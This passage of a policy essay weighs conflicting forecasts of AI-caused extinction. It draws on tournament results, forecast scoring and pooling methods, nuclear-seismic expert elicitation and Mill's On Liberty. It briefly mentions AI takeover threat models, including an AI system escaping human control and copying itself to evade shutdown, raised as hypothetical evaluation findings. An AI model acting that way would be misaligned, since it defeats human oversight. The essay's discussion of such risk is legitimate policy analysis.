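The definition of disaster matters more in that case. When the organisers asked about AI killing over 60% of humanity within five years, instead of an existential catastrophe, the concerned side's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly a third of the gap depended on whether a disaster had to kill nearly everyone.

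Little of the remaining disagreement seems to come from facts that only one side knew, since the two sides spent so long exchanging arguments. Different expectations about timing and different outlooks probably account for most of it. But that conclusion rests on ruling out other causes, because nobody measured outlook separately from the estimates it is supposed to explain. The proportions also come from 22 people selected for disagreeing, and may be quite different among AI researchers in general, many of whom have never heard the arguments.

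The Forecasting Research Institute could run two further experiments. The first would randomly assign experts and superforecasters to answer in percentages or in odds, with or without examples. This would separate the effects of the format and the examples, which the institute's public survey combined. The second would test whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects, and whether such people forecast well. The institute lists both questions as open, and forecasts on subjects where the answer will be known within a few years could settle them.

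## Whether track records or averaging can settle the disagreement

The two sides still disagreed after months of argument. A government that wants one number could trust whoever has forecast best, or combine everyone's estimates with a formula. The 2022 tournament has now produced some evidence about both methods.

### The first results from the tournament

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and the progress of AI. On AI, the institute compared what happened with the probability that each group had given it:

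| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

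Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the superforecasters were further from the truth. The four rows are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because all four results came largely from language models improving faster than almost anyone expected.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which put them closer to the actual results on AI and further off on climate technology. Perhaps people who know a technology well tend to be optimistic about how quickly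 it will advance, in which case the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that anyone who insists on using such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that specialists forecast less well. The results so far do not support that preference.

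Participants in both groups forecast much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But on average they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This is a reason for caution about track records in general, because a rule that always predicts no change will score well until something unprecedented happens. Such a rule would put the chance of extinction at zero even in the year it occurred.

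The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. So a government can't justify adopting the low estimates, or the high ones, by saying that better forecasters hold them. A modest relationship could still have gone undetected, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is.

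### Predicting progress and predicting harm

The AI results give some reason to adjust the superforecasters' estimates. Their extinction estimates are low partly because they expect AI to develop slowly, and they have underestimated its speed so far. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold when the organisers asked them to assume very powerful AI by 2070. Someone who trusts superforecasters about most things but thinks they have misjudged the pace of AI could reasonably use a figure a few times higher than their published one. That figure would still be well below the AI experts' median under the same assumption.

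The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and the 38 answers provide no evidence about that. Someone who correctly predicts that a machine will soon win a mathematics medal may still be wrong that it will ever kill anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that somebody who has predicted several AI milestones correctly will probably predict the next ones well. But they think exam scores are too remote from practical work to show even whether AI will replace workers. Exam scores would be much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction.

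More results will come in 2030. One forecast concerns whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been less wrong about the speed of AI progress, but the result won't settle the dispute about harm.

### How scores treat unlikely events

Even a long record might not help, because the usual scores are poor at judging very small probabilities. The Brier score, which squares the error, barely distinguishes 0.38% from 3%. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Here are both penalties for three forecasts of whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard. Two are the groups' actual figures, and the third is an imaginary sceptic's.

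| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001% | 1.000 | almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

AI did reach the standard. Under the Brier score, the sceptic who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scored only slightly worse than the person who said 2.3%. Under the logarithmic score, the sceptic did far worse, because the gap between two forecasters' penalties depends on the ratio of their forecasts rather than the difference. If AI had failed, all three would have received small penalties under either rule.

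Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these heavy penalties push estimates of AI risk upwards. They argue that a forecaster who isn't sure of the exact probability will sensibly report the higher end of the plausible range. Suppose you think the chance of some event is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Your expected logarithmic score is best if you report the mean, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure but about fifty times the lower one. It is hard to see this as a distortion, though, because if you give each figure an even chance of being right, your overall probability for the event is about half a per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that the rule rewards reporting the mean, but object that the mean may not be what people ordinarily call their true belief.

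### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's more important argument is a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it. The second does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating small risks is empirically undetectable. If so, someone with an excellent record could still overestimate the risk of extinction by a factor of ten thousand.

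The number is so large because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Averaged over all events, the honest one gains about 0.000025 points per forecast under the logarithmic rule. Luck moves each individual score by about half a point. Luck averages out, but only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number required is roughly

*N* = 1.645² × 2 × 0.5² ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion,

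where 1.645 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants to get a round figure, and for the case they describe a hundred million is, if anything, too low.

But that case is unusual because it assumes that the two people forecast different events. Most of the luck then comes from one of them happening to get harder questions or more surprising outcomes. In a tournament, everybody answers the same questions. Our two forecasters would get identical scores on 99% of them, so the luck would cancel, and the fault would become detectable after about a hundred thousand questions under either scoring rule. Only events with a true probability below 1% can separate the two forecasters, so a tournament that asked only about such events would need somewhat more than a thousand questions.

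Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the probability that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none happen would be fairly strong evidence against the forecaster. It is therefore too strong to call such exaggeration "undetectable", although 38 questions on assorted subjects are certainly too few to detect it.

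By the same arithmetic, very low estimates are much harder to support with a track record. To show that events someone calls one-in-a-million really happen less than once in ten thousand times, we would need about 30,000 such forecasts, with none of the events occurring. Showing that they happen no more than once in a million times would take three million. No one will ever have a record that long. In a short record, underestimating a risk can even look like skill. If someone says one in a million about 20 events that each have a 1% chance, there is an 82% probability that none of them happens, and that person will then outscore someone who correctly said 1%.

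Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates severely, and the penalty is infinite for anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs. But nobody could impose that penalty after an extinction, and until then the person who said zero would have the best score.

A good forecasting record on one subject also may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if a forecaster with a good record on elections announced without evidence that aliens will land within a year, we would not believe it, because alien landings are too unlike elections. The same applies if that forecaster puts the chance of AI killing everyone at one in a million. The low figure may be right, but the forecaster has to argue for it, just as someone who gives a high figure does.

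### One number from five

If no one's track record stands out, a government might average the forecasts. There is good evidence that averaging works on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts on the 38 resolved questions was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The median may also have beaten a rule that predicts no change, though not one that extends the existing trend.

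Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. It can't remove a mistake that everybody makes, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who forecast AI risk make many of the same ones. On the Olympiad question, for example, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% were both far too low, so any average of the two would have been far too low as well.

Averaging very small probabilities raises a further difficulty, because different averages give very different answers. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 25%. (The group is invented, but the tournament's answers were spread more widely.) The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by five, is about 5.7%, and the median, which is the middle figure, is 0.4%. For the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*),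 multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. The odds here are 1 to 999,999, 1 to 9,999, 1 to 249, 3 to 97 and 1 to 3, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 750, or a probability of about 0.13%.

| Formula | Result | Expected deaths | If the highest estimate were 50% | If the lowest were one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.7% | 455 million | 10.7% | 5.7% |
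| Median | 0.4% | 32 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.13% | 11 million | 0.17% | 0.03% |

The largest result is more than forty times the smallest, although all three formulas use the same five opinions. The 25% estimate accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the arithmetic mean, which would hardly change if the other four people all said zero. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the sceptics. If one of them answered exactly zero, as seven people in the tournament did, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said.

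The median doesn't change when an extreme estimate becomes more extreme, which protects it against cranks and typing errors, but it depends on who is in the group. If two more people joined and both said 0.0001%, the median would fall from 0.4% to 0.01%.

### What each formula takes for granted

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the five is right and each is equally likely to be. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing today and another says the chance is one in a billion. If either might have misunderstood how the bridge works, most of us would stay off it. The arithmetic mean, 10%, is consistent with that caution, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about one in 60,000.

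The geometric mean fits better when each estimate reflects different evidence. Suppose an outsider gives a company a 10% chance of failing this month, and an auditor who has seen its accounts gives it 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and would still be about 5% if the auditor had said one in a billion. The geometric mean is about 0.3%, which better reflects what the auditor seems to know. It has also scored slightly better than the arithmetic mean in tests on geopolitical and similar questions, but those tests are of little help in choosing between 5.7% and 0.13%, for the same reason that track records are of little help.

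In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg work out more exactly when each method recovers the evidence behind people's opinions. Suppose two people start with the same opinion about how biased a coin might be. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the coin is probably close to fair. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically, they reach the opinion they would have held after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That opinion is centred in the right place, but it is only as confident as half their evidence would justify. Pooling arithmetically goes badly wrong, because it leaves them thinking that the coin favours either heads or tails and is unlikely to be fair.

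Whether that favours the geometric method depends on what the two people report. If both have seen large samples of equal size, and each gives only a probability that the next toss will land heads, the arithmetic mean comes close to the right answer. Likewise, if one inspector finds 1 faulty machine in 1,000 and another finds 100 in a different 1,000, the combined rate is about 5%, the arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 10%. The geometric mean of odds would give about 1%.

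Neither case closely resembles p(doom). Nobody has a sample of AI takeovers to count. The coin example requires people who began with the same opinion and then saw different evidence, while the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project had heard largely the same arguments and seem to have begun with different opinions. When starting opinions differ, geometric pooling averages those as well. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that geometric pooling is therefore the wrong method if you want a colleague's evidence but not their prior opinion.

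The evidence doesn't determine which formula to use, so the official who chooses one is partly deciding which error to risk. With the arithmetic mean, one alarmed expert in five can raise the figure enough to justify severe restrictions, and if that expert is mistaken, the state will harm the developers it stops. One very confident sceptic can bring the geometric mean close to zero, leaving everyone else exposed to the danger if the sceptic is wrong. Whether or not the state should act on a pooled figure, it should not present that figure as settled by statisticians.

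### Rival studies of earthquakes

Officials have faced this problem before, with nuclear power stations. In 1886 an earthquake badly damaged Charleston, South Carolina, and geologists long considered it peculiar to that area. By the 1980s the US Geological Survey was less sure, and advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider how likely a similar earthquake was elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, where many reactors stood.

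Two large studies followed. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the commission, asked experts individually about earthquake sources and ground shaking, and combined their answers for 69 reactor sites. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, covered most of the same sites but put its geologists into teams and had its own analysts choose and weight the models of ground shaking. The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order of danger. But their estimates of how often strong shaking would occur at a given site differed greatly, and Livermore's were consistently higher, according to a 1997 review by the National Research Council.

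Comparing means made the conflict look worse. The two studies' medians were much closer together, because Livermore's experts disagreed more widely and, as the National Research Council explains, an arithmetic mean over several orders of magnitude gives most weight to the largest numbers. Livermore's researchers first traced the difference to technical choices, such as the smallest earthquake worth counting. That explained the different answers but not why competent people had made such different choices. They later concluded that the cause was how the studies had elicited the experts' opinions. Once they allowed for this, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

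Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) are more guarded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, writing that nobody fully explained the differences. They were the seven members of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The commission, the Department of Energy and the industry's institute had set up the committee in 1993. Some of these sponsors wanted it to work out which study was right, but it decided to write a procedure for future studies instead.

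The procedure aims to establish the range of interpretations that the informed technical community could support, and how much credibility each deserves, rather than to produce agreement. Budnitz and colleagues thought that experts were unlikely to settle on one interpretation of such limited evidence, and that no single interpretation was correct anyway. To establish this range, the committee separated three roles that experts often mix up. An expert acting as a proponent argues for a particular model, but the same expert acting as an evaluator must judge all the models fairly, including rivals to their own. An integrator then describes the whole community's views, which may differ from the integrator's own.

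The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes how a full study now runs. A team collects data and holds a workshop on what is missing. At a second workshop, proponents of competing models defend them against challenge. The team then builds a weighted set of models. At a third workshop, it examines what the models imply for the hazard and answers reviewers' questions. The reviewers follow the project throughout and must approve how the team carried it out. The result should show the best estimate, how opinion is distributed around it and the limits of what is defensible.

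The team must leave out any interpretation it considers indefensible, because a wild figure can distort the result even when given a token weight. The 1997 report's sponsors similarly worried that weighting every expert equally might let a single outlier determine the answer. But the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. It also admits that no numerical test can prove that a team has found the true range of informed opinion, so confidence in the result has to come from the procedure and the reviewers.

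The National Research Council liked the separation of roles but doubted that experts can assess what their whole profession thinks. It also suggested that combining opinions by judgement may be at least as valid as combining them by formula. Regulators have still kept the procedure. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, American reactor operators used it to reassess their sites, and Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have used it too.

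### What earthquake experts have to work with

A similar study of AI would be useful because it would replace a list of p(doom) figures with a range and the reasons for each part of it, and would make specialists state the case for models they reject. The Livermore affair also shows that experts with much the same data can differ by orders of magnitude largely because of how they were questioned. Some of the disagreement about AI might disappear if researchers asked experts for odds instead of percentages.

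Differences in the questions people were asked probably don't explain most of the disagreement, because the two sides in the 2023 project answered identical questions and their medians still differed by a factor of about 170.

Earthquake experts also start with far more evidence. They have records of many small earthquakes, measurements of shaking, maps of faults, and traces of prehistoric earthquakes in the ground. Budnitz and colleagues call even this inadequate, especially in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are so rare that scientists do not fully understand their causes. But experts learn something from every large earthquake, and the committee could say that a few thousand years of records from the site would end the argument. The only uncertainty left would be chance, as when someone knows a die is fair but not how it will land. For AI, the equivalent would be records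 from many other civilisations that had built machines cleverer than themselves. Researchers can study accidents with today's systems, but experts disagree about whether those accidents resemble what a far more capable system would do.

This makes it harder to decide which opinions are defensible. Seismologists can reject a model that conflicts with recorded shaking or with the physics of how waves travel through rock. A team studying AI would have no such test of whether a superintelligent system would seek power, or whether people would notice in time and stop it. Concerned researchers might want to exclude Thorstad's one in five million as absurdly confident, while sceptics might want to exclude every estimate that rests on a long theoretical argument. Whoever appointed the team would strongly influence the range it reported.

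## Mill on acting upon opinions that may be wrong

Since neither track records nor averages yield an estimate that everyone accepts, a government that restricts AI will be acting on an opinion that may be wrong. So will a government that leaves AI alone because it thinks the danger is small. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asked when people may act on opinions they can't be certain of. His answer lets people who reject an estimate argue against it, but doesn't give them a veto over what the government does. This might surprise opponents of regulation, because Mill stressed human fallibility and thought society needed a good reason to restrict anyone.

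### Silencing an opinion and acting on it

Chapter 2 of *On Liberty* defends freedom of thought and discussion. Mill's first argument is that an opinion the authorities want to suppress may be true. They deny this, but they might be mistaken, and by suppressing the opinion they decide the question for everyone else. He calls this an assumption of infallibility. He doesn't object to certainty itself, so a minister may be completely convinced that AI is harmless, or that it is deadly, and do nothing improper until he or she stops other people from hearing the opposite case.

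Ten (2009), in *Mill's On Liberty*, objects that people who suppress an opinion need not claim that it is false. They might fear that it is true, or find it offensive. A government could suppress high estimates of AI risk to prevent a fall in share prices, or low ones to preserve a treaty, without caring who was right. Mill's partial answer is that whether an opinion does harm is itself a matter of opinion, so a censor who appeals to harm still assumes infallibility, but about the harm instead of the opinion's truth. This answer works against a censor who is sure of the harm, but less well against one who admits to being unsure.

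According to Ten, Mill cared most about how people hold their beliefs, and thought they could have "rational assurance" only if they had heard the objections from people who believe those objections. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration met that standard better than most, since each had to listen to someone from the other side and summarise that person's view.

Mill then raises an objection to his own argument. Governments act on fallible judgement all the time. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, and nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. On this objection, they may also suppress opinions they sincerely believe are dangerous, and accept that they will sometimes make a mistake.

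Mill accepts that governments must act on judgements that may be wrong, but argues that suppressing an opinion requires assuming much more than acting on one does. We may presume that an opinion is true if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it, but not in order to prevent people from refuting it. In Mill's view, we are entitled to act on an opinion as if it were true only while everyone is completely free to contradict it.

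As far as this argument goes, a government may therefore tax, license or cap AI development based on an estimate that many competent people reject, though it must still let them dispute it. If officials adopted the figure of 3% and barred universities from publishing lower ones, they would destroy the freedom to dispute the figure, which was their justification for acting on it. A government that left AI alone and punished researchers for alarming the public would lose its justification for inaction in the same way.

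This protection covers discussion, not conduct. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill’s On Liberty Obsolete?*, points out that Mill used "discussion" fairly narrowly, to mean roughly the exchange of opinions that can be true or false. In Mill's own example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Estimating the chance of extinction is clearly discussion, but publishing a model's weights probably isn't, because the publisher is supplying a tool rather than asserting anything. On this reading, the state may weigh the harm and benefit of releasing weights as it would for other conduct.

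Opinions can do harm too. An argument about AI might persuade a government to ban a technology that would have cured diseases, or to ignore a danger that kills people. *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, a 2000 article, attributes the tension between unqualified freedom of speech and the harm principle to the traditional interpretation of Mill. Blasi argues that Mill weighed the harms of free discussion in general, judged the benefits greater, and saw no need to repeat the comparison for each opinion.

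Blasi also stresses that Mill feared private pressure on speakers at least as much as the law. That fear is relevant if Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, is right that senior people in the industry are franker about the danger in private than in public. Critics would then have had no chance to test what insiders really think, and the estimates that survived public debate would deserve somewhat less trust.

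Mill's reply does not help a government choose between contested estimates. He describes an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it, but participants in the 2022 tournament defended estimates from one in a million to 37% for months, and nobody refuted either figure. His condition would allow a government to act on either one. Narayanan and Kapoor want a stricter condition, that reasonable people could not reject the estimate. Nothing in chapter 2 supports this condition, so it needs a separate argument about what a state owes citizens who disagree with it.

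### Doubt about dismissals

People appeal to human fallibility more often against alarm than against reassurance. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, criticizes opponents of regulation for using scientific uncertainty to ignore calls for action. It also quotes the charge that SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most capable AI models, would "inevitably" discourage innovation. That charge is itself a very confident prediction. If uncertainty is a reason to distrust forecasts of catastrophe, it is also a reason to distrust forecasts of the harm a law will do.

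A little doubt can greatly change a very low estimate. Suppose someone accepts David Thorstad's figure of one in five million but admits a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken, and thinks the risk would be 1% in that case. The overall probability is then about 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which is 500 times the original figure. For someone who accepts Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the same two assumptions lower the estimate only to 98.9%.

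Fallibilism therefore seems to favour the worried side, though the arithmetic isn't decisive. Thorstad may already have allowed for mistakes when choosing such a low figure. The two 1% figures are also invented, and anybody who applied them to every subject could never put the chance of any disaster, however absurd, below one in 10,000. Still, the example shows that a very low estimate requires great confidence in one's own reasoning. A sceptic who calls the future of AI unknowable can't consistently claim that much confidence.

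Mill also observed that people who distrust their own judgement often trust the circle around them, and that they belong to that circle by accident. The causes that made a man a Churchman in London, he wrote, would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. In the 2022 tournament, far more of the experts than of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting. If they had made different friends at university, some of the experts might now be sceptics and some of the superforecasters might be worried. Both groups therefore have a reason to give less weight to their colleagues' agreement, though this doesn't show that either group is wrong.

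### Mistakes that nobody could correct

Mill trusted human judgement because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He thought experience alone isn't enough, because people have to discuss what it means. If a government levies a bad tax, businesses close, voters complain, and a later government can repeal it. An unjust war is worse because the deaths can't be undone, but the survivors can at least learn from it.

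Mill says we can rely on a judgement only while we keep the means of correcting it at hand. His argument counts against leaving AI alone, since that policy also rests on a judgement, that the risk is small enough to accept. A government that wrongly dismissed the danger would discover its mistake too late to prevent extinction, or never, and nobody would survive to learn from it or correct it.

However, the same argument would forbid far too much if it ignored probability. A new particle accelerator or a message beamed to another star might conceivably end humanity, and a state that banned everything with such a risk would ban a good deal of science. The argument therefore needs a minimum probability, and people disagree about whether AI reaches it. Decision theory addresses whether the state should guard against the worst case when people don't agree on a probability.

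It also matters whether humanity would get any warning. The expert panel's median forecaster thought it more likely than not that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050. If such disasters come first, people can learn from them and Mill's remedy will work, though only after terrible harm. Some of the worried participants in the 2022 tournament replied that an AI might need to succeed only once. The two sides therefore disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and whether experience can correct mistakes about it.

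Discussion without much experience has not worked well so far, since months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind in either the tournament or the 2023 project. Mill expected wrong opinions to yield to fact and argument only gradually. There is ample time for that if the sceptics in the 2023 project are right that AI will not displace humans as the main force shaping the future until about 2450, but very little if Paul Christiano is right that the risk of takeover within three years is high.

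### When a restriction removes the evidence

An unnecessary restriction is easier to correct than extinction, because a later legislature can repeal it. But the legislature might never discover that the restriction was unnecessary. Suppose a state forbids anyone to train an AI system above a certain size, and nothing goes wrong. Supporters of the ban will say that it worked, and opponents will say that nothing would have gone wrong anyway. No observation can settle the dispute, because nobody has built such a system.

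Everyone in this example is still free to speak, so the state hasn't silenced an opinion in Mill's sense. But the opponents can no longer get the evidence they would need to win the argument. The sceptics in the 2023 project, for example, would have worried more if evaluators had found that an AI system could copy itself and evade shutdown. A ban that kept anyone from building a system capable of this would also prevent evaluators from testing for it.

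A rule against publishing model weights raises a different difficulty, because researchers outside the AI companies use published weights to study how a model works and check its maker's claims. Without them, most evidence about the danger would come from companies with products to sell and from researchers given access by those companies or the state. Critics could still dispute the official estimate, but they would have to rely on other people's tests.

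On the other hand, nobody can recall weights once they are public. If researchers later found that a published model helped people to make pathogens, the state would know it had been wrong to allow the release but could do very little about it. Publication makes it easier to discover a mistake about the risk but harder to repair it, and people need to do both to correct their mistakes in the way Mill had in mind.

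A government can reduce the loss of evidence. It could give independent researchers secure access to restricted models and let approved laboratories run some experiments above the size limit. It could also give the law an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make their case again in light of what people have learned since. These measures carry risk, because an approved laboratory could lose control of a system just as a company could. But anyone who accepts Mill's reason for trusting human judgement should prefer such a restriction to an indefinite ban that nobody can test.

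### What makes a risk "definite"

So far the argument has been about when people may rely on an opinion. Chapter 4 of *On Liberty* deals with the conduct that society may control. Mill writes there that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" when it involves definite damage, or "a definite risk of damage", to an individual or the public.

Mill is discussing private vices here. He thinks nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. He contrasts the policeman's case with what he calls contingent or constructive injury, the vague loss that society suffers when people live badly without failing in any specific duty or hurting any particular person. He thinks society can put up with that loss for the sake of freedom. He never says exactly what makes a risk definite, and the word could mean at least three things.

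It could mean that people know the probability, at least roughly. Compulsory vaccination would meet this standard. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a reply by supporters of compulsory vaccination to their critics, justifies the policy by the harm principle. Many of the people forced to get vaccinated would never have infected anyone, but doctors can use past outbreaks to estimate how often infections spread. No p(doom) would meet the standard, however high or low, because there are no past cases to count.

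Mill probably didn't mean that a state must know the probability of harm before it acts, since his own example would fail that requirement too. He had no figures for how many crimes succeed because a policeman is drunk. In chapter 5 he speaks simply of "damage, or probability of damage". The requirement would also prevent a state from acting against a new danger until there were enough victims to count.

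The bioethicist John Harris holds that the state should restrict freedom only when dangers are real and present, not future and speculative. In contrast, Gyngell and Douglas (2014), in *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, find a plausible case for restricting some of the genetic choices that parents may one day make for their children, even though much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

"Definite" could instead mean that we can say how the damage would come about and who would suffer it. This fits the passage better, because Mill contrasts definite risks with injuries that have no "assignable" victim. The victim need not be named, since Mill includes risks to the public, and extinction would affect every member of the public. The mechanism is also fairly clear for some routes to catastrophe, such as somebody using AI to design a pathogen. For loss of control, Carlsmith's six steps describe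 a mechanism, although sceptics doubt that the steps would follow one another.

It is less clear whose conduct would create the risk. Each developer might do no harm on its own, while competition pushes them all to take chances. Gyngell and Douglas describe a similar problem with height. If every parent chose taller children, no child would gain an advantage, and everyone would pay for bigger buildings and more food. They think the state could be justified in intervening, even though no individual parent has done any harm.

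Scholars disagree about whether Mill would allow this. Some think he permitted interference only with conduct that itself causes harm, while others think he permitted any interference that prevents harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that Mill at least did not limit interference to the immediate cause. In an 1868 letter, for example, he wanted stronger action against receivers of stolen goods, because professional thieves could not exist without these receivers. A seller of advanced chips might be comparable if a customer's system caused a catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect, because nearly everyone who buys chips has a lawful use for them.

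If a describable mechanism were enough to make a risk definite, the size of the probability would hardly matter, and a contested estimate would be no obstacle to regulation. But then almost anything could count as a definite risk. Mill warned that nearly any freedom could fairly be described as making crime easier.

That argument supports the remaining meaning, a risk above some minimum size. *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle* attempts something similar in medicine. It looks to Mill for a principle that would let the state overrule parents' decisions about their child's treatment only when those decisions threaten serious harm. Extinction would easily meet that threshold, which concerns only how bad the harm is, so AI would require a threshold of probability, and Mill never gives one.

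Whether the state could act would depend on the threshold. About half of the participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% or more, so with a threshold of 1% the state would still face experts split over whether AI met it. About nine in ten put the chance at one in a million or more. A threshold that low would avoid most of the disagreement, but it would also cover nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. States already control nuclear material and dangerous pathogens tightly, so including them isn't absurd, but a risk of one in a million would hardly justify the most burdensome restrictions.

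There may be a way to judge risks without such numbers. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes a risk's probability from how normal it would be for the harm to occur. Roughly, a harm is normal if it would need no special explanation. If a careful, sober driver hits a pedestrian, people look for a cause such as a burst tyre or a patch of ice, but if the driver was drunk, nobody asks how it could have happened.

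Applying this distinction to AI restates the disagreement without settling it. Sceptics think extinction would need a lot of explaining because so many things would have to go wrong, while Soares and others think the same of survival because so many things would have to go right. But the distinction helps explain why people who discuss the same steps can still differ so much about the overall probability.

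Of the three meanings, a describable harm to particular people or the public fits Mill's text best. A contested estimate can then satisfy the clause, which brings the conduct within society's authority but doesn't settle whether society should use it. Mill says in chapter 5 that only damage or its probability can justify interference, but that neither always does. Competitors for a job, for example, harm one another, and society lets them because everyone is better off when people compete. The size of the probability matters when society decides whether interfering would do more good than harm.

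### Poisons and the unsafe bridge

In chapter 5, Mill considers how far the state may go to prevent crimes and accidents. He accepts that the state need not wait for a crime to happen, but he thinks governments are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent than the power to punish. His main example is poison, which the state could ban if people used it only for murder. But poison also has innocent uses, so a ban would hurt people who mean no harm.

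He therefore prefers lighter measures. The state may require a warning label, because no buyer can wish to be ignorant that a substance is poisonous. It may also make the seller record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Where there is no prescription, it might require a witness. But Mill rejects a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because this would always add expense and sometimes make the poison impossible to obtain.

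Like poison, AI has both harmful and innocent uses. A state following Mill's example of poison might register large training runs and purchases of advanced chips, and require companies to publish safety test results. These measures would also produce evidence about the risk, which a ban might prevent people from collecting.

But Mill's register deters poisoners by making them more likely to be caught after the crime. It would do little to stop a person who was willing to die, or an AI system that had escaped human control, and nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. For the worst outcomes, a register is useful only if it helps officials notice the danger beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky would say that superintelligence resembles a poison with no innocent use, since he thinks everyone will die if anybody builds it. If he is right, Mill's reasoning supports a ban, but sceptics deny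 that building it would kill everyone.

Mill also gives only limited protection to a company's freedom to sell. Trade affects other people, so he places it within society's authority. He defends free trade mainly because it works better than price controls, and he objects to bans on poison because they restrict the buyer. On this view, the strongest complaint about a limit on chip sales would come from the researcher who cannot get chips, not from the company that loses the sale.

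His other example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If an official knows that the bridge is unsafe and has no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the official should warn him and let him decide. A reader might conclude that the state has to be certain before it uses force, in which case no estimate of AI risk would be enough to justify force.

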